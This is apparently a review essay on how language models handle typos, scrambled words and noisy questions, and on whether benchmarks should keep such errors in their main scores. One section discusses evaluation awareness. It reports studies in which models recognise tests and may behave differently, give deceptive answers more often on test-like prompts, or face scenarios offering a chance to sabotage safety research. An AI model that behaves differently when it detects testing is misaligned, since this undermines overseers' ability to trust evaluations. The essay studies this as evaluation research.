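The models' low scores may come partly from the prompt. Kang and colleagues write that models had to give both the restored expression and its meaning, but the basic prompt in their appendix requests only the meaning. If they used that prompt, a model could give the correct meaning and still lose the point for not writing out the expression. The step-by-step reasoning prompt does include an instruction to reconstruct the order, which could explain much of DeepSeek-V3.2's rise from 20.1% to 62.2%. With a prompt that requested only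 the restored expression, recovery was 43.5% on a sample of 200 inputs. The gap between models and people is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

OrderProbe also tests whether a model knows the expressions. In a small check, two models restored 30.6% of common expressions and 10.2% of rare ones. In another check, models restored 30.4% of real expressions and 16.8% of invented ones.

Kang and colleagues' scores only weakly support their conclusion that models often grasp the meaning of a shuffled expression without recovering its order. An automatic score for the quality of GPT-4o's explanations fell from 0.88 for expressions in the right order to 0.46 for shuffled ones. When they tested the scoring method on prepared explanations, correct ones averaged about 0.8 and overly literal ones 0.44. GPT-4o must therefore have failed to recover the meaning of many shuffled expressions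 as well as their order.

### Why scrambled words stay readable

According to a popular internet meme, people can read words with shuffled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Words such as "form" and "from" should cause trouble, because readers can't tell them apart once the order of the inner letters is lost. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such words in the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts with about 1.09 million distinct words.

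Only 1,372 of these words, or about 0.12%, can be turned into another word by reordering their inner letters. If all the letters can move, as in "listen" and "silent", the number rises to 13,904, or 1.27%. Sperduti and Moreo see the rarity of such pairs as one reason scrambled text stays readable.

These percentages count each distinct word once, but some of the ambiguous words are very common. The corpus contains roughly 100 million words of running text. Multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences, or one word in 40, when the first and last letters stay in place. When all letters move, it gives about 36 million, or one word in three. Many of these are short words such as "how" and "who".

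Context usually shows which word is meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word in its original sentence and had BERT choose among the candidates. BERT chose correctly in 96.6% of cases when only the inner letters could move and in 97.0% when all letters could. When the right word was "form", it chose "form" over the far more common "from" 99.7% of the time, so it was not simply picking the more common word. It did worse when both words fit similar sentences, correctly choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time.

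The rest of the sentence was always clean in this test. The result shows how much information an intact context contains, but a reader of fully scrambled text has to work out the context as well.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, seem to contradict this, because they found that context hardly matters. They scrambled the inner letters of a word in a passage and compared a Llama model's internal representation of it with that of the original word. When a quarter of the inner letters had moved, the two representations were nearly identical by the last layer. When all of them had moved, the similarity was only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Blanking out every other word in the passage made little difference to either result.

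The choice of words explains much of the disagreement. Wang, Gu and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters, and "relatinioshp" is almost certainly "relationship" whatever the context. The studies also used different models. Llama reads from left to right, so its representation of a word can't draw on the words that follow, while BERT uses the words on both sides. The two studies' results are consistent if the letters are enough to identify most long words and context is needed mainly for short ones.

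Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models on a version of Wikipedia with the inner letters of each word sorted alphabetically. A model trained this way averaged 0.675 on eight language tests, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. Four times as much training raised its average to 0.709, although the normal model got no extra training. This suggests that performance on these tests depends little on the order of inner letters. But sorting gives a word the same new spelling every time, which the model can learn like any other, so the result doesn't show that models can handle random typos.

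### Correcting errors and leaving the rest alone

Grammatical error correction is older than any of these tasks. A system receives a sentence, often written by someone learning the language, and returns a correct version with as few changes as possible. As with shuffled words, several answers can be right. "He have a dogs" could become "He has a dog" or "He has dogs".

A system can fail by missing errors or by changing text that was already correct. The CoNLL-2014 competition, long a standard test for this task, therefore combined precision $P$, the share of the system's changes that were right, with recall $R$, the share of the needed changes that it made:

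$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

This formula weights precision more heavily than recall. A system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with the figures reversed scores 0.44. Question answering has no comparable penalty, since a model can misread much of a sentence and still pick the right option.

Some errors are hard to notice because they produce real words. Wali and Nisioi (2025), in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, give an example from Hausa, a West African language. Writing "ba shi" as one word, "bashi", turns a sentence that says the food is not delicious into one about delicious food bought on credit. A model may answer a question about this sentence without detecting the error.

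Wali and Nisioi injected errors into more than 400,000 Hausa sentences, mostly misplaced spaces and plain letters in place of special Hausa ones, and trained several models to correct them. The test sentences needed about 50 word changes per 100 words. That fell to 7.9 after correction by M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, and to 27.1 after correction by GPT-5.1, which had no special training for the task. Evidently, a strong general model isn't necessarily a good corrector, at least in a language with relatively little training text. A native speaker accepted only 71.6% of the best system's corrections in a sample of 500.

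Scores on correction tasks are hard to relate to scores on misspelled questions because the two kinds of task use different texts. Mibayashi and Ohshima note that the existing collections of Japanese typos, taken from the revision histories of Wikipedia and GitHub, pair each error with its correction but contain no questions to answer.

### Correcting before answering

A model that can restore misspelled text might answer a question better if it corrects the question first. An experiment from early 2024, *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*, tested this on commonsense questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly without typos. Adding typos to the key word of each question gave 2,458 test cases. GPT-3.5 got 88.8% of them right when it answered directly and 92.0% when it first corrected the question in a separate step, a 28% reduction in mistakes.

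The gain came mostly from correcting easy typos. With badly damaged words, the correction step sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The experimenter suggests that a model largely ignores a word it can't read, whereas a wrong correction gives it a readable word that changes the question. GPT-3.5 also tried to correct questions that contained no errors, and did so less often when the prompt said that the text "may or may not" contain mistakes. A fair test of this method should therefore also put the clean questions through the correction step, to see how many it spoils.

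Newer evidence is less encouraging. Wali and Nisioi tested whether models could tell if one Hausa sentence follows from another. Accuracy was about 73% on clean text and 64% on text with errors, and correcting the text first raised it only to 66%. On maths problems, correction did not recover the lost accuracy.

When the same model corrects the question and answers it, the correction adds no information that the model couldn't get from the original. It can still help, because the model then reads familiar words instead of fragments, but the model has to settle on one reading of each damaged word before it starts to answer. Showing it both versions of the question would let it reconsider a bad guess. A model that reasons in writing can do much the same by restating the question, as GPT-4 did with the scrambled maths problem. Claude Opus 4.5 gained little from written reasoning, which suggests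 that little of its remaining loss can be recovered this way.

### Is handling errors a separate skill?

If handling errors is part of general ability, a model's score on the clean version of a benchmark should largely predict its score on the noisy version. If it is a separate skill, some models should do better on noisy text than their clean scores predict, and the same models should do so across benchmarks.

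Some evidence suggests that handling disordered text is a skill separate from general ability. The same typos can lower the scores of models with similar size and clean accuracy by very different amounts, as in the voice-assistant tests. In Brom and Weigang's experiments, training on text with errors also raised one model's scores on noisy text while its scores on clean text stayed the same. But general ability clearly helps. Tsuji and colleagues put typos into as many as 16 tokens of a word's definition, and larger models stayed ahead of smaller ones even with many typos. The best evidence for a separate skill would be finding that models which cope unusually well with errors on one benchmark also do so on unrelated ones, but none of these studies checked this.

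It is also unclear whether restoring disordered text and answering questions about it are the same skill. If they are, models that restore text well should also answer well, and training that improves one should improve the other.

The scores published by Cao and colleagues allow a rough check of whether models that restore text better also keep more of the gain from the evidence. Across the 19 models they tested on scrambled words with the first and last letters in place, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.6. Much of the correlation comes from three OpenAI models that did well on both tasks. Among the other 16, it is about 0.36, which could easily be due to chance. Falcon 180B recovered 83% of the text and kept 62% of the gain, while Flan-T5 XXL, an older Google model, recovered none of the text and kept 74%. With 346 questions, the difference in the gain kept may be due to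 chance, but the difference in recovery certainly isn't.

A model evidently doesn't need to be able to write out the original text to use it. This doesn't prove that the model reads the text by some other means, because the recovery task also requires it to copy a long sentence exactly. Flan-T5 XXL may have recognised the words but failed to copy the sentence.

Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on Wikipedia text in which some words had two neighbouring letters swapped, much like ordinary typos. The model became much better at restoring sentences whose words kept their first letters, but hardly better at answering questions. When they shuffled all the letters of some words in the training text instead, the model improved at both tasks. If both tasks relied on a single skill, the first kind of training should also have improved both.

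It may soon be possible to test this on more models. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) describes early training in which a model restores text after a program has replaced, for example, 3–8% of the characters. If such a model also lost fewer points on misspelled questions than one trained without the task, that would be good evidence that restoring text and answering misspelled questions draw on a shared skill.

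Wang, Gu and colleagues found that certain attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, concentrate on the pieces of a scrambled word, and that more of these heads become active as the scrambling gets worse. Switching them off would show whether restoring the text and answering questions both depend on them.

On present evidence, restoring text and answering questions probably both begin with the model recognising the damaged words. Restoring then requires an exact copy of the original, while answering requires only the information relevant to the question. A good recovery score therefore can't replace testing a model on misspelled questions.

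A more direct test would use questions that a model answers correctly when they are clean. The model would restore the noisy version of each question and, in a separate run, answer it. If it gave the right answer to 95% of the questions it restored correctly but only 60% of the others, restoring and answering would be closely linked. If it gave the right answer to 90% of both groups, the two skills would be largely separate. The comparison should use questions with equally severe errors, because badly damaged words make both tasks harder and could make separate skills appear linked.

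## Whether errors should stay in the main test

Both sides of this debate want evaluators to measure how well models handle typos, but they disagree about whether the main score, the one people quote, should depend on it. One side wants a main test without language errors and a separate noisy version. The other wants the main test to resemble the messages people send, including their mistakes.

### The case for a clean main test

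Chizhov and colleagues accept that the language errors in HellaSwag can also test a model's capabilities, but they call the difficulties these errors cause "orthogonal to commonsense reasoning". A test of common sense should therefore leave the errors out.

The case against accidental errors is especially strong because nobody chose how many there are. The 2026 audit found errors in 46% of HellaSwag's prompts from video captions and 24% of those from how-to articles. A smaller detector flagged 20% of the questions in PIQA but only 3% in the English part of Global PIQA, which people had corrected by hand. Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4% on PIQA and 84.6% on the English part of Global PIQA. Only testing the model on a clean copy of each PIQA item could show how much the errors lowered its score, or whether errors in the wrong options raised it.

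The case for a clean test holds even if "orthogonal" is too strong a word for how knowledge relates to handling errors. The two are related, since a reader needs some understanding of a lacrosse match to see that "ield" should be "field", and more capable models tend to handle typos better. But they still deserve separate scores, because some models with similar knowledge differ in how well they handle errors.

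A benchmark's makers could also label and correct the accidental errors, which would provide an error rate and a clean copy, and keep the original text as the noisy version. That would be a reasonable use of an old benchmark, but the evaluator couldn't vary the error rate, and many of the errors in HellaSwag would still be in the distractors.

### The case for realistic errors

Romanou and colleagues worry that clean benchmarks overestimate how well models perform in use, because real questions contain typos and odd phrasing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* similarly argues that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already prepared, with the relevant facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed. A score on such questions shows what a model can do for a lawyer, which is an upper bound on its performance.

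People often say that AI will help those who can't get a lawyer. Whether it does depends on the lower bound, which is how well the model handles what those people write. At least one side had no lawyer in 27% of American federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and in about three quarters of the cases filed in state courts each year. If the upper bound rose while the lower bound stayed the same, current benchmarks would show only the rise.

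Typos are probably a small part of this gap, since correcting them would not supply facts that a filing leaves out. In a survey the paper cites, American judges and court clerks described filings by people without lawyers as hard to read, with important facts missing or buried in a long story.

The paper's experiment used 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and three small OpenAI models. One test added typos to the questions, and another surrounded or interrupted them with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell in both, and the models' ranking changed, although that can easily happen by chance with 100 questions. The experiment compares clean questions with altered copies, which Chizhov and colleagues also recommend. The argument about lawyers is a good reason to measure the lower bound, but a separate score can do that.

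A more practical argument for keeping errors in the main test is that developers may leave out a separate noisy score if it is poor. Even if they publish it, many readers will look at only one column of a leaderboard. If the errors are in the main test, nobody can leave them out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* similarly predicts that developers will put more work into the lower bound once scores make it visible.

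This is a real risk, but combining clean and noisy questions into one score is a poor way to address it. A developer could raise the combined score just by improving the model's knowledge, and users who make typos would not learn that the model still handles typos badly. Leaderboard organizers can instead require separate scores for the clean and noisy versions.

### Do accidental errors resemble users' errors?

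Even if the main test should contain realistic errors, the accidental errors in existing benchmarks may not be realistic. Many of HellaSwag's come from a 2018 language model, and others from video captions. Most of its items have an error in a wrong answer option, which people seldom include when they ask a chatbot a question. The misread numerals in ThaiExam came from scanning software, which makes different mistakes from a person typing.

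The errors in PIQA are probably closer to those of users, because crowd workers typed the questions. But a paid worker writing a test item types differently from someone who wants a quick answer on a phone. The fact that real users make errors is therefore a reason to collect real messages, but it gives little support to leaving old benchmarks uncorrected.

### Test sets from real users' messages

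Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose a way to build such test sets for subjects that need expert judgement, such as health, finance and news. They take prompts from places where people really ask about these subjects and edit them as little as possible. They write that a set made only of polished expert questions "will miss important failure modes".

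Goldfarb and colleagues use real prompts, prompts written by experts, and synthetic prompts. The experts cover situations that users seldom bring up, while the synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and are paired with existing prompts for controlled comparisons. About 65% of the set stays the same from one round to the next so that scores remain comparable. They keep the prompts secret to stop developers from optimising for them. They tested whether their automated judges agree with experts about news answers, but that test does not measure how much the messy phrasing affects the models.

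The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evidence that phrasing can matter a lot. It collected 3,152 messages from about 750 people in 49 countries who were trying to find out whether they were talking to an AI. In ambiguous situations, only 31% asked directly. Whether a model admitted to being an AI depended more on the phrasing and context than on which model it was. UK AISI also found that the human messages were far more varied in meaning than machine-written ones. However, that variety lies in how people approach the question, and adding typos to a direct question would not make it indirect.

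Evaluators sometimes have a language model play the user instead of collecting messages from real people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Most simulated users wrote far more than real ones, revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic. This is plausible, but they compared how the users behaved, not how well the chatbot served them.

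They also ran a grammar checker on the users' messages:

| User | Error rate | Words per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9.2 | 150 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to be a human user | 2.1 | 418 |
| Gemma 3, told to be a human user | 2.0 | 309 |
| GPT-5.2, told to be a human user | 9.9 | 659 |
| UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages | 10.8 | 90 |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made far fewer errors than people, but GPT-5.2 and UserLM made slightly more. GPT-5.2 also wrote more than four times as much as real users, so a similar error rate doesn't make the simulation realistic. It also doesn't show that the errors were of the same kind. A rule-based checker can also flag correct text, such as unusual names, as errors.

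Real messages are harder to use as test items because they come without an answer key. If someone writes "whats good for my back the blue ones didnt help", there is no single right answer, and it isn't clear what the blue ones are. Experts or judge models have to grade the replies, and typos can affect judge models too. An evaluator can keep only the messages with one clear answer, but those are probably tidier than the rest.

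The choice of messages also matters. Liu and colleagues took the real conversations in their comparison from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-1M, and they warn that these collections may not represent how people use chatbots now.

### Can clean prompts give a test away?

Unnaturally clean prompts might also help a model recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models whether recorded conversations came from tests or from real use. Given a random test conversation and a random real one, the models rated the test conversation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two groups differed in many ways, so this result doesn't show what role spelling played.

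The nearest measurement comes from a research post, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*. The post describes generator models that imitate the first messages of real users in WildChat. Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user while testing another model, used one of these generators in tests for flattery. A judge then compared the first message of an audit with a real one and chose which was real. It chose the audit's message 23% of the time without the generator and 47% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

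The style of a prompt can therefore reveal that it is a test. But the generator imitates everything about real messages, including length, tone and subject, so typos may have contributed little to the effect. Whole conversations became no harder to recognise as tests. The judge recognised them mainly by their harmful subjects and stories that developed too neatly.

Other studies suggest that the format of a prompt matters more than its spelling. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had small models explain why they took a prompt for a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons. In the largest models tested, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, they made up about 60%. Rewriting the prompts to remove such cues changed the models' verdict from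 test to real use in 48% of cases on average. Adding typos to a multiple-choice question doesn't change its format, so typos alone would leave the most obvious cue in place.

Format also makes evaluation awareness hard to measure. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell benchmark questions from casual chats. The probe may then learn to recognise the format instead of the test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two by also using test questions written casually and real requests formatted like a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Devbunova that the usual probes mainly track format.

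*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used such a probe to choose more natural versions of 371 role-play prompts. The probe classed 26.4% of the rewritten prompts as real use, compared with 14.8% of the originals and 15.1% after random changes to the sentences. Six models gave deceptive answers less often on the rewritten prompts, by about 25 percentage points on average. However, one published example turns an instruction to play an employee who spreads rumours into a request for advice on how to spread them. The models may therefore have answered differently because the task had changed, not because the prompts looked less like tests.

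*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates cues in the task itself from cues in its surroundings, such as the user's messages. Anthropic makes the same distinction and counts implausible user behaviour among the cues that test makers can usually avoid. But a suspicious task is still suspicious when the messages are more natural. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks in a realistic test environment, the best model could tell them from real use only 62% of the time. Scenarios that gave a model the chance to sabotage safety research remained easier to recognise.

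Whether a model can tell it is being tested matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of knowledge. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared tidy, exam-like prompts with terse, practical ones on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The framing changed the style of the answers far more than their accuracy. Test awareness is therefore a weak reason to add typos to a knowledge benchmark like MMLU, though none of these studies measured the effect of typos alone.

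### One score or two

Suppose model A scores 90% on the clean version of a test and 70% on the noisy version, while model B scores 85% and 80%. Which model is better depends on how many of a user's messages contain errors. If that share is $s$, the expected scores are

$$A(s) = 90 - 20s, \qquad B(s) = 85 - 5s.$$

They are equal when $15s = 5$, so B is the better choice once more than a third of the messages are noisy.

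| Share of noisy messages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 85% |
| 20% | 86% | 84% |
| 33.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 70% | 80% |

If a benchmark had such errors in 20% of its items and reported one score, A would lead B by 86% to 84%. A company whose customers make errors in half of their messages would then choose A, although B would serve them better. The company couldn't work this out from the published scores, because A's 86% could come from 90% on clean items and 70% on noisy ones, or from 86% on both. With separate scores for clean and noisy items, each company can weight them by its own share of messages with errors, which it can estimate by reading a sample.

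In general, the share at which the two models are equal is

$$s^* = \frac{C_A - C_B}{D_A - D_B},$$

where $C$ is a model's clean score and $D$ its drop. This assumes that A has both the higher clean score and the larger drop. If $s^*$ is above 1, A is better even when every message is noisy.

In Brom and Weigang's English results, the further-trained Laya led Jev by 1.2 points on clean text but trailed it by 2.7 with the heaviest mixture of errors, so Jev is the better choice once about 31% of the messages are that noisy. For the two Qwen models in the voice-assistant test by Ganesh and colleagues, that share is about 90%, so the model with the better clean score remains the right choice for nearly everyone.

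These thresholds are sensitive to small errors in the scores. If B's noisy score in the invented example were 77% instead of 80%, the threshold would rise from 33% to 42%. With about 700 items, chance alone could produce that three-point difference in the score.

The user's errors also have to resemble those in the noisy version. Brom and Weigang found that leaving out accents in Portuguese had no detectable effect on Jev's accuracy. If a company counted every message with a missing accent as noisy, it would overestimate how much its customers' errors matter. Reporting separate scores for different kinds of error would solve this.

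If a leaderboard still needs a single number for its ranking, its operator can average the two scores with published weights, such as 80% for the clean version and 20% for the noisy one. The noisy score then counts toward the ranking, and readers who disagree with the weights can use their own.

### Pairing real messages with corrected copies

An evaluator can also start from real messages and write a corrected copy of each. The originals contain real errors at their natural rate, and the corrected copies show how the model performs without them. Goldfarb and colleagues already include companion prompts for controlled comparisons, so a test set like theirs could easily include corrected copies.

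As in correcting a benchmark, the editor has to guess what the writer meant. "Can i take ibuprofin with asprin" has an obvious correction. In "is it safe to leave the over on", the writer probably meant "oven", but might have meant "cover". The evaluator could ask the writers of unclear messages what they meant, or leave those messages out and report how many there were.

Comparing a model's performance on original and corrected texts measures only the effect of spelling and grammar errors. An experiment cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* suggests a way to measure the effects of other flaws in the writing too. In a mock online court, ordinary people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each draft, rated the ordinary people's drafts lower overall. The difference in a model's performance on the two sets of drafts would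 reflect missing facts and confusing order as well as typos.

Researchers can also add real misspellings to an existing benchmark. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected typos from Wikipedia edit histories and put them into the test sets of two benchmarks. This method keeps the answer key and the clean version. However, misspellings in an encyclopedia may differ from those in chats, and choosing which words to misspell at random doesn't reproduce where people make mistakes.

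In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), real misspellings did much less harm than artificial ones, but much of the gap may come from artificial errors that changed the numbers in the problems. The study tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, on 400 maths problems from GSM8K. The model solved 76.5% of them with misspellings from a Wikipedia list and 37% with swapped characters. The list contains no numerals, so the quantities stayed intact, whereas swapping characters can change a number and with it the answer. A fair comparison would protect the numbers in both versions and misspell the same share of words.

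### Limiting claims to what was tested

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* focuses on the claims that people base on scores. The paper argues that evaluators have an "evidential responsibility" to report which inputs they tested, whether the altered questions keep their original meaning, and how they checked the grading. Evidence on one point doesn't settle the others. For example, a noisy version can contain exactly the kind of errors a claim is about and still be useless if those errors make its questions unanswerable.

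If a developer tested typos and learners' grammar errors separately, it shouldn't claim that the model handles both together. It should test the combination or say that it hasn't. If altering the text may also have changed the task, the evaluator should attribute the lower score to the whole procedure, not just to the language errors.

The same applies to grading by a judge model. On AlpacaFarm, the paper's judge agreed with people in 69 of 96 comparisons, or 72%. Agreement ranged from 62.5% for prompts imitating learners' English to 87.5% for prompts that also had typos. With only 24 comparisons per condition, this is weak evidence that the judge's reliability varies between conditions, but the overall figure of 72% doesn't rule it out.

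This rule leaves open what evaluators should test. A developer could meet it by testing only clean questions and saying so, but people who make typos would then learn nothing about how well the model works for them. The rule constrains developers more when they make broad claims. A clean test can support the claim that a model knows school science, but a developer who claims that it can answer schoolchildren's science questions also needs to test it on questions as schoolchildren type them.
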